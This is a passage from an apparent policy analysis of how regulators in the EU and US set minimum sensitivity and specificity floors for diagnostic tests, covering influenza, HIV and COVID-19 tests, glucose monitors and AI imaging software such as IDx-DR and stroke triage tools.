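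Such a comparison can also reflect consequences, as the previous section showed, but the Commission does not make that argument.

Regulators also set different minimum requirements for tests for the same disease. In its *Consultation on common specification requirements for in vitro diagnostic devices*, the British government described the EU's requirements for COVID-19 tests as scientifically more stringent than Great Britain's.

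### Deciding which tests need a floor

Consequences more clearly affect which tests fall under the common specifications. Under the EU's diagnostics regulation, a test belongs in class D if it detects a transmissible agent that causes a life-threatening disease and has a high or suspected high risk of spreading. A test for an infection belongs in class C if there is a significant risk that a wrong result would cause death or severe disability to the person tested or their offspring. Tests that no other rule covers fall into class B.

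The Commission's common specifications apply to certain class D tests, so moving a test out of that class can remove the obligation to meet a minimum sensitivity and specificity, as happened with COVID-19 tests. In the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Advice from the Medical Device Expert Panels* (2024), experts concluded that vaccination, earlier infections and milder variants had made the disease no longer life-threatening for the general population. They still considered the risk of spread high, so the deciding factor was severity. They listed delayed care and further transmission as harms of a false negative, and needless isolation, follow-up testing and treatment as harms of a false positive. They judged that a wrong result does not usually cause death or severe disability in the general population.

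In March 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national regulators, changed its guidance accordingly. Self-tests for SARS-CoV-2 moved to class C and other tests for the virus to class B, according to MedTech Europe's *The Medical Device Coordination Group In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Classification Guidance* (2025). Team-NB's *Important update on the classification of IVD's* (2025), from the association of notified bodies, explains that the common specifications, which contain the floors, are no longer mandatory for these tests, but that notified bodies still regard them as the state of the art and recommend following them. Each maker must decide what to do, and its notified body must confirm the decision.

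The minimum stayed at 80% throughout. Its legal force changed because COVID-19 became less dangerous, whereas a regulator using the formulas would have recalculated the number. Under the new guidance, tests for any virus could also return to a higher class if its epidemiology changes. The expert panel noted that the existing specifications would then leave regulators better prepared than they were in 2020.

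EU reference laboratories check the tests that remain in class D, and BSI, a notified body, tells makers that the common specifications containing the floors will feed into those laboratories' test plans. The specifications took effect on 25 July 2024, two years after the Commission adopted them. During those two years, makers could instead rely on specifications from 2002.

The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024) would add common specifications for tests for hepatitis E, toxoplasmosis, malaria, chikungunya, dengue, West Nile virus and Zika, with a two-year transition. Its preamble repeats the reasons for the 2022 regulation almost word for word. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the draft. The list of EU legislation in nlfnorm.cz's *EU regulations for in vitro diagnostic devices*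 showed no amendment in May 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list omits some other recent acts.

### The US floors for rapid influenza tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a fuller account of its reasons for the floors it set for rapid influenza tests. The FDA regulates medical devices in three classes. Class I devices must meet only general requirements, class II devices may also have to meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices need individual approval. In 1982, when laboratories used influenza reagents mainly to look for antibodies, the FDA put the reagents in class I. Rapid tests for influenza antigens, which give a result within 15 to 30 minutes, later came under the same rule. About 12 were on sale by 2014.

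In 2014 the FDA proposed moving influenza virus antigen tests to class II. It explained in *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Influenza Virus Antigen Detection Test Systems* (2014) that the tests had performed poorly during the 2009 pandemic and that, according to anecdotal reports, some of the resulting misdiagnoses had serious or fatal consequences. It said that after a false negative, a patient may miss the right treatment and receive an unnecessary one, and health authorities may fail to control an outbreak. After a false positive, doctors may delay treating the patient's actual infection, and authorities may isolate people or trace contacts unnecessarily.

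The FDA's final order (Federal Register, 2017) requires a test to meet one of two sets of minimums for sensitivity and specificity. Which set applies depends on the comparator, the method the maker uses to establish who really has influenza. Each set specifies a minimum for the study's estimate and another for the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval, the lowest true performance still compatible with the data.

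| Comparator | Influenza type | Sensitivity estimate | Its confidence bound | Specificity estimate | Its confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleic acid test | A and B | 80% | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Viral culture | A | 90% | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Viral culture | B | 80% | 70% | 95% | 90% |

The confidence bound prevents a maker from passing because of a few lucky results. A test that detected exactly 80% of cases would need about 80 positive specimens to meet the 70% bound. A maker must meet the minimums separately for each type of specimen it claims the test can use, such as nasal or throat swabs. The FDA also requires makers to check their tests against current strains every year, because the virus mutates.

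Viral culture detects live virus, while nucleic acid tests detect its genetic material and are more sensitive. A rapid test will therefore tend to miss a larger share of the cases found by a nucleic acid test than of those found by culture, which could explain why the minimum for influenza A is ten points lower with the nucleic acid comparator. With that comparator, the FDA calls the measures positive and negative "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. One commenter warned that buyers might compare two products' percentages without noticing that their makers had used different comparators. The FDA acknowledged that some devices would not be directly comparable, but it kept both options because culture is reliable when laboratories perform it correctly.

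Another commenter asked why the FDA required only 80% when its 2011 guidance had recommended 90% for influenza tests. The agency replied that the 90% applied to nucleic acid tests, which can reach a higher sensitivity than antigen technology allows. The new floor was higher than the FDA's earlier recommendation for antigen tests, which was only a confidence bound above 60% for influenza A and 55% for influenza B.

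This reply is probably the clearest evidence on the premise in either jurisdiction. A patient with undetected influenza faces the same illness whichever kind of test missed it, yet the FDA asks for 90% from one technology and 80% from the other. The FDA explained the difference by what antigen tests can achieve. It could have argued instead that a less reliable result is still useful if it arrives within half an hour, because doctors can act on it before the patient leaves.

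A third commenter complained that the criteria seemed "subjectively defined" and that the FDA had chosen them to remove older products from the market. The agency denied this aim and said its data were meant to illustrate the range of performance among tests on sale, given the limits of the technology, not to demonstrate statistical validity. It pointed out that some tests had poor sensitivity even in their makers' own studies and did considerably worse in published field studies. Neither the proposal nor the final order contains a calculation deriving 80% from the listed harms.

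The formulas from the previous section would not have led to that number either. Suppose a fifth of the patients tested have influenza. A test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is then better than both treating nobody and treating everybody if B/C is between 0.25 and 19. A test with 55% sensitivity and the same specificity is better than both if B/C is between about 0.36 and 8.4. Counting only the harms that the FDA listed, there would therefore be a case for rejecting the weaker test and accepting the stronger one mainly if the benefit of treating a real case were between 8.4 and 19 times the harm of a needless treatment. That may be a reasonable view, but the FDA did not state it. The calculation also leaves out the spread of infection, which was one of the agency's main concerns and would increase B.

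### What changed after the influenza order

The order took effect in February 2017, but the FDA gave makers of existing tests until 12 January 2018 before it would enforce the minimums. It judged that a longer delay would pose an unacceptable risk to public health, while a shorter one might have disrupted supply. The deadline came almost nine years after the pandemic that exposed the problem.

There is little evidence of what happened to the market. In *FDA flu reclassification*, the distributor McKesson told customers that they could no longer buy tests that failed the new standards. This suggests that the floors had some effect, but it does not show how many tests left the market or how many their makers improved.

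There is better evidence that newer designs outperform older ones. *Cost-Effective Respiratory Virus Testing* reports a meta-analysis in which conventional rapid tests had a sensitivity of 54.4% for influenza A and 53.2% for influenza B. Tests with a digital reader, which replaces a person's judgement of a faint line, had sensitivities of 80.0% and 76.8%. The FDA's minimum of 80% is therefore close to the average for tests with a digital reader and far above the average for conventional ones.

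The order cannot explain all of that difference. Digital readers were available years earlier. *Assessment of potential factors associated with the sensitivity and specificity* describes Wisconsin clinics that switched to one, the Sofia test, between October 2012 and April 2013. The meta-analysis compared two kinds of product, not the market before and after 2018. The floor may have sped up a change that was already under way, which would still be useful.

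Passing a floor before sale also does not guarantee the same performance in use. The Sofia test's package insert gave a sensitivity of 90% for influenza A and 89% for influenza B. *Factors influencing sensitivity of a rapid influenza diagnostic test*, a study of Wisconsin schoolchildren from 2015 to 2020, found that the test detected 77.9% of influenza A cases and 71.1% of influenza B cases. Both estimates are below 80%, although the FDA would not use this study to judge compliance, and the insert's figures may come from a different comparator. Sensitivity fell from 84.2% one day after symptoms began to 52.4% by the fourth day, so a maker that recruits patients early in their illness will pass more easily than one that tests whoever comes to the clinic.

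In *Rapid Influenza Diagnostic Tests*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still describes these tests as having limited sensitivity, though it notes that those with readers do better. In *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza*, it does not recommend them for hospital patients. A test can therefore meet the FDA's minimum for sale and still be unsuitable for the patients whom a missed case would harm most. The FDA's minimum is the same for all patients, and the CDC addresses the greater risk to some of them by advising doctors to limit the test's use.

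### Floors for readings that are not yes or no

Sensitivity and specificity apply only to results that sort people into two groups. A glucose monitor reports a number, which people with diabetes use to decide how much insulin to take. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose to a level that causes seizures or death, while too little leaves it high, which usually does harm more slowly. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A reading of 300 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the true value is 250 may change the dose a little, but a reading of 110 when the true value is 60, also an error of 50, could cause someone to miss an emergency.

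The FDA's rule for integrated continuous glucose monitors, 21 CFR 862.1355, sets separate minimum accuracy requirements for low, middle and high readings. These monitors use a sensor under the skin and can send readings directly to an insulin pump, which may adjust the dose without anyone checking it. The FDA created the category when it authorised the Dexcom G6 in 2018. The maker must run a clinical study comparing the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The percentages below are minimums for the 95% confidence bound in adults.

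| Sensor reading | Share that must be close to the blood value | Share that must not be far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, the bound for readings within 20% of the blood value must also exceed 87%. The monitor must never read above 180 when the blood value is below 70, because a pump might then give insulin to someone who already has too little glucose. It must also never read below 70 when the blood value is above 180. The FDA allows no more than 1% of measurements to show glucose rising when it is falling fast, and the same limit applies in reverse.

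The rule is strictest about errors that would lead to the opposite of the right treatment. For readings below 70, the share that must be close to the blood value is 15 percentage points higher than in the middle range. But the rule is looser about how large the errors can be. A reading of 60 counts as close if the blood value is 75, an error of 20%, and the limit on large errors is slightly looser than in the other ranges.

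The FDA groups results by the sensor's reading rather than the true value. The requirement therefore resembles a minimum predictive value more than a minimum sensitivity, because it concerns how far a user can trust a low reading. This suits a device whose readings lead directly to action. However, if the sensor reports a true low as normal, the error counts against the middle range, where many accurate readings may outweigh it.

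Clinical error grids link accuracy to consequences more explicitly. *Evaluating Clinical Accuracy of Systems for Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* (Clarke, Cox and colleagues, 1987) plots each meter reading against the true value and divides the chart into five zones according to the treatment that would follow. Zone A contains readings within 20% of the true value, along with those that correctly show low glucose. Errors in zone B are larger but would not lead to harmful treatment. Readings in zone C would lead a patient to correct an acceptable level, those in zone D to leave a dangerous level untreated, and those in zone E to take the opposite of the treatment needed.

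Clarke and colleagues drew these boundaries from their own assumptions about treatment. For *A New Consensus Error Grid to Evaluate the Clinical Significance of Inaccuracies in the Measurement of Blood Glucose* (2000), Parkes, Slatin and colleagues instead asked 100 physicians to judge the risk of different errors and built a new grid from their answers. The international standard for home glucose meters, ISO 15197:2013, uses this new grid and requires 99% of results to fall in zones A and B. It also requires 95% of results to be within 15 mg/dL of the true value at low concentrations or within 15% at higher ones.

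The grids come closer to the premise than any of the floors for infectious diseases. Clinicians first judge what a patient would do with a wrong reading and how much harm would result, and the regulator then limits the readings that lead to harm. The same approach could work for any system that produces a score, as long as people know what action follows from each range of scores. But the grid determines only which errors count as dangerous, not whether 99% or 99.9% of readings must avoid them, and the text of the FDA's rule does not explain its percentages either.

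## A home HIV test approved below the recommended floor

In 2012 the FDA approved a home HIV test whose sensitivity fell short of the floor its own advisers had recommended. The decision is a good check on the premise that floors follow from the consequences of missed cases, because the FDA had forecast how many infections the test would find and how many it would miss. On that premise, the roughly 3,800 infections it was expected to miss each year should have counted heavily against approval, but the forecast became a main argument for approving the test.

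### Where the two floors came from

The test, OraQuick, detects HIV antibodies in fluid from the gums and gives a result in 20 minutes. The FDA approved a version for trained staff to use on oral fluid in 2004. The agency approved rapid HIV tests only if the lower confidence bounds for sensitivity and specificity were both at least 98% (Klein, 2006, *OTC HIV Rapid Tests*). OraQuick passed, with a sensitivity of 99.3% and a lower bound of 98.4%.

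Cowan (2006), in *Summary of 11/3/05 BPAC Session*, traces the 98% floor to June 2000, when the FDA's Blood Products Advisory Committee agreed to it. In November 2005 the agency asked the committee whether the same floor should apply to home tests. Members wanted a home test to be at least as accurate as the simple professional tests already allowed outside laboratories. But they also said the FDA could be flexible about results among ordinary users, because an unattainable requirement might keep home tests from becoming available. The summary does not estimate the harm from each extra missed infection.

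According to Malone's *The Next Step for HIV Home Testing*, the committee then recommended a confidence bound of 95% for home use. This recommendation was advisory. A home HIV test is a class III device, so the FDA could weigh each product's benefits and risks.

### What happened when people tested themselves

The maker, OraSure, first watched untrained people use the kit. Its sensitivity in their hands was 97.9%, according to Scientific American's *Over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test*. For the final trial, OraSure enrolled 5,798 people at 20 sites, 17 of them in areas of high prevalence. Participants took the kit home and used it alone, and OraSure compared their results with laboratory tests of their blood.

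Specificity was 99.98%, well above the floor. Sensitivity was only 92.98%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.64% to 96.92%. The kit detected 106 of 114 infections, according to aidsmap's *US regulators set to approve HIV home-testing kit*. About one user in 100 could not get a result.

The trial had 114 infected participants, so a test could miss at most one of them and still have a lower confidence bound above 95%. Even a test that missed none would have had a bound of 96.8%, so this trial could never have met the 98% floor for professional tests. But OraQuick's low sensitivity was a bigger problem than the sample size, because the estimate itself was below 95%.

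OraSure could not find the cause of the eight misses, which did not cluster in any demographic group. According to the magazine POZ, user error probably contributed, as did testing too soon after infection for antibodies to appear. If so, some of the gap between home and professional results may reflect when people took the test rather than how well they used it.

### What the FDA's forecast implied

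The FDA's staff combined the trial results with published data on HIV prevalence and transmission. They predicted that 2.8 million people would use the test in its first year, that it would find about 45,000 infections that existing testing would miss, and that about 3,800 infected users would get a false negative. If sensitivity were at the lower confidence bound, false negatives would rise to about 7,000.

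The staff also expressed the trial result as 13 true positives for each false negative, compared with the 19 to 1 the committee had recommended. (Malone's article misprints this as a ratio of true positives to true negatives.) These ratios are another way to express sensitivity. A test that detects 95% of infections and misses 5% has a ratio of 19 to 1, and one that detects 93% and misses 7% has a ratio of about 13 to 1.

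Sensitivity floors are useful because a false negative can be worse than no test. The formula for cases where the alternative is to act on nobody assumed that a negative result leaves people as they would have been without the test. However, an infected person who gets a false negative may put off a better test or take more risks with partners. Leaving false positives aside, OraQuick does more good than harm as long as the harm of a false negative is less than 13 times the benefit of a true positive. At the lower confidence bound for sensitivity, the limit is about 6.5 times. A floor of 95% would be right only if the harm were 19 times the benefit. That ratio is implausible for people who would otherwise not have tested, since they were already unaware of their infection and could already pass it on.

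False positives hardly affect the balance. POZ reports one for every 3,750 true negatives, and a laboratory test should correct the error.

The forecast may have been too optimistic. It implies that about 1.9% of users would be infected, close to the share in a trial that recruited mostly in high-prevalence areas. *Use of a home-use test to diagnose HIV infection* reports that an earlier product, which let people collect blood at home and post it to a laboratory, sold 174,316 kits in its first year, and that 0.9% of users tested positive. The FDA predicted 16 times as many users and twice the prevalence. But errors in these two numbers would change the infections found and missed in the same proportion, so the ratio would still be 13 to 1.

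### Compared with what?

On 15 May 2012 the committee voted 17 to 0 that the test was safe and effective for its purpose and that its benefits outweighed its risks. One member, Steven Pipe, said he could not disregard the quarter of a million Americans with HIV who had not been tested. The FDA approved OraQuick on 3 July, according to AABB, an association of blood banks. *Supervised and Unsupervised Self-Testing for HIV in High- and Low-Risk Populations* attributes the approval to the test's potential to prevent transmission by letting more people learn their status.

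The committee started from the accuracy of professional tests when it recommended the floor, while the forecast compared the home test with no test. An infected person who would otherwise go to a clinic is worse off using the home test, which misses about six more infections in every 100 than a professional test does. An infected person who would otherwise go untested gains a 93% chance of detection. The overall effect depends on how many infected users are in each group. The table shows the change in diagnoses per 1,000 infected users, assuming the professional test has a sensitivity of 99.3%.

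| Infected users who would otherwise take a professional test | Change if home sensitivity is 92.98% | Change if it is 86.64% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +930 | +866 |
| 50% | +433 | +370 |
| 90% | +36 | −27 |
| All | −63 | −127 |

Diagnoses fall only if more than about 94% of infected users skip a professional test because they use the home test, or 87% at the lower sensitivity. The true share was probably much smaller. OraSure reported that 41% of the people newly found to be infected in its trial had never taken an HIV test before. The table counts only diagnoses, so it leaves out the harm of false reassurance.

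The committee had made the same comparison in 1994, when, according to Cowan, it agreed that the benefit of reaching people whom other HIV testing had missed outweighed the risks of home collection kits.

OraQuick therefore supports one half of the premise and undermines the other. The consequences of errors did drive the decision, but they favoured a lower floor than the one the committee had based on existing tests. A strict 95% rule would have kept out a test that was very likely to increase the number of people who knew they had HIV. The recommendation was still useful because it made the shortfall clear, and the panel had to justify accepting it. The FDA could also tell buyers to expect one false negative for about every 12 infected users.

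### Later tests and a floor in law

The FDA's *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Serological Diagnostic and Supplemental Tests* (2022) wrote accuracy floors for professional HIV tests into law. The lower confidence bounds for sensitivity and specificity must be at least 99% for laboratory tests and 98% for tests intended solely for use at the point of care, such as in a clinic. Some commenters found this too strict, and one proposed an estimate of 99% with a lower bound of 95%. The FDA refused, saying that every approved test had met its criteria in the main clinical study and that weaker tests could give many more people wrong results, leading to needless treatment, missed treatment and further spread of HIV.

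Here the agency was again comparing new tests with existing ones, which makes sense for professional tests because a clinic patient would otherwise get an existing test. The agency left home tests out of the order, saying they involve different risks and performance considerations.

Three years later the FDA approved a second home test, INSTI, which uses blood from a finger prick. The agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes a US study in which 1,544 people obtained valid results while staff observed them. The test detected all 23 infections, but with so few cases the lower confidence bound for sensitivity was 85.69%, slightly below OraQuick's. To show a bound of 95%, the maker would have needed at least 72 infected participants and no misses, which at the same prevalence means testing about 4,800 people.

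The FDA acknowledged that new infections are hard to find in the United States because prevalence is low. It relied partly on results from the professional version, which had met the 98% floor, and on studies in Canada, Congo and South Africa, where the home test detected 112 of 117 infections. In two of the five misses, an observer read the kit as positive but the user recorded a negative. The lower bound in those studies was 90.31%, still below 95%. The agency had no single study showing that home users would reach the old recommended floor, so it combined evidence about the product with evidence about its users.

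For a buyer choosing between the two kits in a pharmacy, the alternative to OraQuick is now INSTI rather than no test. *Finger-Stick Whole Blood HIV-1/-2 Home-Use Tests* found that home tests using blood, like INSTI, were more sensitive than those using oral fluid, like OraQuick. A floor justified by the lack of alternatives should rise as better tests appear, although some people will still refuse to prick a finger.

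Evidence on what happened to users after 2012 is much less detailed than the forecast. *Modelling the Potential Population Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Self-Testing for HIV* found that sensitivity among lay users ranged from 66.7% in one small South African pilot to over 99%. In 2015, only 56% of American men who have sex with men reported having an HIV test, according to *Development of an Agent-Based Model to Investigate the Impact of HIV Self-Testing*, although the CDC recommends that they test at least once a year. Home testing had evidently not closed the gap, but this figure doesn't show how many infections OraQuick found or missed. *HIV self-testing and the global diagnostic gap* argues that the slow introduction of self-tests worldwide delayed diagnosis and treatment. Keeping a test off the market also harms people, and studies of the test's accuracy don't measure that harm.

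### Can frequent testing make up for low sensitivity?

COVID-19 raised the same questions, and *Preparing for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Self-Testing Implementation* drew explicitly on the experience with HIV. Mina, Parker and Larremore (2020) argued in *Rethinking Covid-19 Test Sensitivity* that regulators should judge a whole testing regimen instead of a single use of a test. In 2020, PCR tests were expensive and results often took days. They can also stay positive long after a person stops being infectious. Because the virus multiplies quickly early in an infection, a cheap rapid test used several times a week could detect an infection soon after PCR would have, and in time to isolate the person.

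Repeating a test detects more infections, but fewer than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a test that detects 70% of infections each time would detect 91% after two tests and 97% after three. But someone who swabs badly or carries little virus is likely to get a second false negative. People may also test less often than planned, or take more risks after a negative result. False positives accumulate as well. With a specificity of 99%, an uninfected person who tests twice a week for ten weeks has an 18% chance of at least one false positive.

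A mass-testing pilot in Liverpool gave critics strong evidence: García-Fiñana and colleagues (2021) found that a rapid test used on people without symptoms detected only 28 of 70 infections that PCR had identified. Supporters replied that many of the people it missed carried too little virus to be infectious. The two sides partly disagreed about who counts as a real case. PCR is a good reference standard for infection, but a programme meant to stop transmission needs to find people who are infectious.

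A floor for a single use, like the EU's 80% for rapid antigen tests, doesn't account for any accuracy gained by repeating the test. A regulator could instead set a floor for the full testing schedule, but would then need evidence that people follow it. The FDA took a step in this direction in 2022, when it advised people to repeat a negative home antigen test after 48 hours, and to test a third time if they had no symptoms.

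### Antibody tests sold without a floor

In March 2020 the FDA allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without FDA review. Companies had to validate their own tests, notify the agency and include warnings with the results. Many tests of doubtful quality reached the market, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. On 4 May the agency reversed its policy. It told commercial makers to apply for emergency authorisation within ten business days and set minimums of 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. Two senior FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel (2021), wrote in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* that in hindsight they would not have allowed sales without review.

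"Better than no test" could also have justified the FDA's March 2020 policy on antibody tests, but the argument was much weaker than for OraQuick. The FDA had not checked how often these tests were wrong, and a positive result led to no treatment. The main danger was a false positive, which could persuade people that they were immune. If 5% of 10,000 people had been infected, a test that only just met the new minimums would produce 450 true positives and 475 false ones. The FDA could judge whether OraQuick's shortfall was acceptable because it had a trial with real users and a forecast of each kind of error's effects. It had neither for most of the antibody tests it let onto the market under the March policy.

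## How accuracy targets have been set for diagnostic software

Software that reads medical images sorts people into cases and non-cases, much as a laboratory test does, and some of it will also be high-risk under the AI Act. It therefore offers the closest evidence on what happens to minimum accuracy thresholds for diagnostic tests when the product is AI. In the United States, accuracy targets for this software are mostly found in companies' study plans rather than in law.

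### The first autonomous diagnostic system

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist.

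Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The software's maker, of which Abràmoff was a director, funded the trial. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and had four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images, which three expert readers graded. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of 621 non-cases, a specificity of 89.5%.

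The published targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. In its decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA attributes them to the expected number of participants and to regulatory requirements fixed in advance. It does not explain how it arrived at those requirements.

The researchers assumed a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5% when they calculated that they needed at least 149 cases and 682 non-cases. The floors were lower, at 75% and 77.5%, and the trial needed enough participants to rule out true values below them. The lower confidence bound for sensitivity was 81.1%, which passes a floor of 75% but would have failed one of 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which the software was wrong about all 40 participants without a complete reference grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, so the trial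 would still have succeeded.

The FDA considered the consequences of errors when it weighed the product's benefits and risks, but it did not connect those consequences to the targets. It noted that a false negative could delay treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly and later screening might detect it. A false positive leads to an examination by an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

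That reasoning would justify quite a lenient floor. Suppose 24% of the people tested have the disease, as in the trial. A system with 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity is better than referring nobody if finding a case is worth at least one needless examination, which it surely is. It is better than referring everybody only if finding a case is worth less than about ten needless examinations, which is doubtful when someone's sight is at risk. The official advice is already to refer everybody, but Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule. For many, then, the alternative is no examination, as it was for many buyers of the OraQuick home HIV test.

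The overall sensitivity also doesn't show which cases the software missed. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, so 24 of its 25 misses were less severe. The trial's main targets didn't distinguish between these groups, but a regulator who considered the consequences of a missed case might set a high minimum sensitivity for sight-threatening disease and a lower one for the rest.

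The FDA then placed retinal diagnostic software in class II. Under the special controls, makers must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, but the agency set no minimums, so the next maker could use different thresholds. A rival system that the FDA cleared in 2022 had to show a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. For a later version of IDx-DR, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the criterion as substantial equivalence to the previous version. Makers of class II devices usually take this route, which requires them to show that a new product is as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on sale. The first product's results can therefore become an informal minimum for later products.

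### Software that changes the order of the queue

In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, which looks for blocked large arteries in the brain scans of suspected stroke patients and alerts a specialist. Radiologists still read every scan as usual. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) requires makers of such software to demonstrate "effective triage", for example by showing that specialists review urgent scans sooner. They must also test enough patients from important subgroups to give a confidence interval for each. The order sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

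ContaCT's maker had numeric goals, but the FDA redacted them from the decision summary, which is available in Innolitics' *ContaCT*. On 300 scans, the software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. For 44 patients whose records allowed a comparison, the software's alert came an average of 7 minutes after the scan, while the radiologist's call came after 59 minutes.

The FDA concluded that when the software misses a blockage, the patient is at no greater risk than under usual care, because a radiologist will read the scan anyway. If so, missed cases are no reason to set a minimum sensitivity, since low sensitivity would only make the product less useful.

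This conclusion depends on what clinicians do when no alert arrives. If they take the lack of an alert as reassurance, a patient whose blockage the software missed could wait longer than without the software. In its 2020 order, the FDA lists the use of alerts for diagnosis as a risk, along with delays for patients whose scans move down the queue. It later sent clinicians a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. *AI in imaging*, a review of the regulations, concludes that close clinical supervision is currently needed to limit the risks of poor performance. The case for a minimum sensitivity is stronger when a regulator has less trust in that supervision.

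Makers of triage software set numeric minimums for their studies. Innolitics lists them for Viz ICH, which looks for bleeding in the brain, and for a product that checks chest X-rays for conditions including a collapsed lung. The maker of cmTriage, which flags suspicious mammograms, based its minimums on radiologists' results, according to the clearance file published by the FDA (2019).

| Product | Condition | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Results |
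|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Diabetic retinopathy | 75% (bound) | 77.5% (bound) | 87.4%, 89.5% |
| AEYE-DS | Diabetic retinopathy | 82% | 87% | 93.0%, 91.4% |
| Viz ICH | Bleeding in the brain | 80% | 80% | 93%, 90% |
| Chest X-ray triage | Collapsed lung | 85% (bound) | 85% (bound) | 88.9%, 90.5% |
| cmTriage | Breast cancer | 80.7% (bound) | 82.6% (bound) | 86.9%, 88.5% |

The minimums do not rise with the danger of the disease. Bleeding in the brain can kill within hours, but Viz ICH had lower minimums than AEYE-DS. The lower minimums would make sense if a missed case in triage does no harm, but the difference may just reflect what each company expected to achieve.

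The FDA has published one accuracy figure for triage software, though not in the special controls. Its *Product Classification* entry for software that prioritises scans with lesions describes effective triage as based on "high sensitivity and specificity >95% AUC". AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A second entry, for other triage software under the same regulation, contains no number. The FDA has also cleared a rib-fracture triage product with an AUC of 0.93, according to *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*, so 0.95 is not a minimum for all triage software.

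AUC is a poor minimum standard because it summarises performance across every possible cut-off, while patients are affected only by errors at the one in use. cmTriage had an AUC of 0.951 and met its minimums at a cut-off that gave 86.9% sensitivity. Its default cut-off gives 93% sensitivity but only 76.3% specificity, below the 82.6% minimum. In a screening population where 0.5% of women have cancer, it would flag about a quarter of mammograms as suspicious. That may be a sensible setting for triage, but meeting the study's minimums at another cut-off does not show how the product performs as users first receive it.

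### Why the FDA left numbers out of its imaging rules

The FDA can set numeric accuracy thresholds in special controls, as it did for influenza tests and glucose monitors, but it does not explain why it left them out for imaging software. Novelty cannot be the whole reason, because the agency set detailed minimums for integrated glucose monitors when it authorised the first one, also in 2018. Clinician supervision might explain the omission from the triage rule but not from the retinal one, since IDx-DR works without a clinician reading the images.

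A more likely reason is that each category is so broad. The triage regulation covers strokes, fractures and breast cancer, which differ in prevalence, in how much harm delay causes and in how hard they are to see. No single pair of minimums would suit them all. Article 15 of the AI Act has the same problem on a larger scale.

The FDA has kept to this approach. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) covers software that takes measurements from scans, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The agency lists suitable accuracy measures and requires results for important subgroups, but sets no minimums. Makers may update the software under a plan agreed in advance if each update meets the plan's performance requirements, so the minimum accuracy is specific to each product.

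Even this review may be reduced. The FDA (2025) invited comments until 27 February 2026 on a petition to exempt several types of radiology software, including triage software, from part of the premarket notification requirement. For exempt software, the agency would no longer check the maker's chosen accuracy minimums before sale.

### The World Health Organization's target for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays and decide who needs a laboratory test. If the software misses a case, that person may get no further check.

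The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes target product profiles, which are guidance for developers on what a useful product would need to achieve, not conditions of sale. Its 2014 profile for a tuberculosis triage test sets a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and an optimal level of 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Having two levels lets the WHO reward better products without rejecting adequate ones, which a single legal minimum cannot do.

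Researchers have used the minimum level to judge commercial software. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on X-rays from South Africa. With sensitivity held at 90%, only five had a specificity above 60%. The confidence intervals for two of those, Lunit and Nexus, included the 70% target.

The shortfall matters more when prevalence is low. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, a product with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity sends 33 people without the disease for laboratory testing for each case it finds. At 60% specificity, it sends 44. A programme with plenty of laboratory capacity might accept 44, while a poorer one might be unable to afford even 33. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the figures are only 1.3 and 1.8. The profile's single specificity target cannot reflect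 these differences, so a programme should treat it as a starting point for its own calculation.

### "As good as a clinician"

A regulator could avoid weighing harms by asking whether software performs as well as the people who do the job now. The maker of cmTriage did roughly this, using results for American radiologists from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which collects mammography data. It required the software's confidence bounds to exceed the bottom of an 80% interval for the radiologists. The software's minimums were therefore some way below the median radiologist's sensitivity of 86.9% and specificity of 88.9%.

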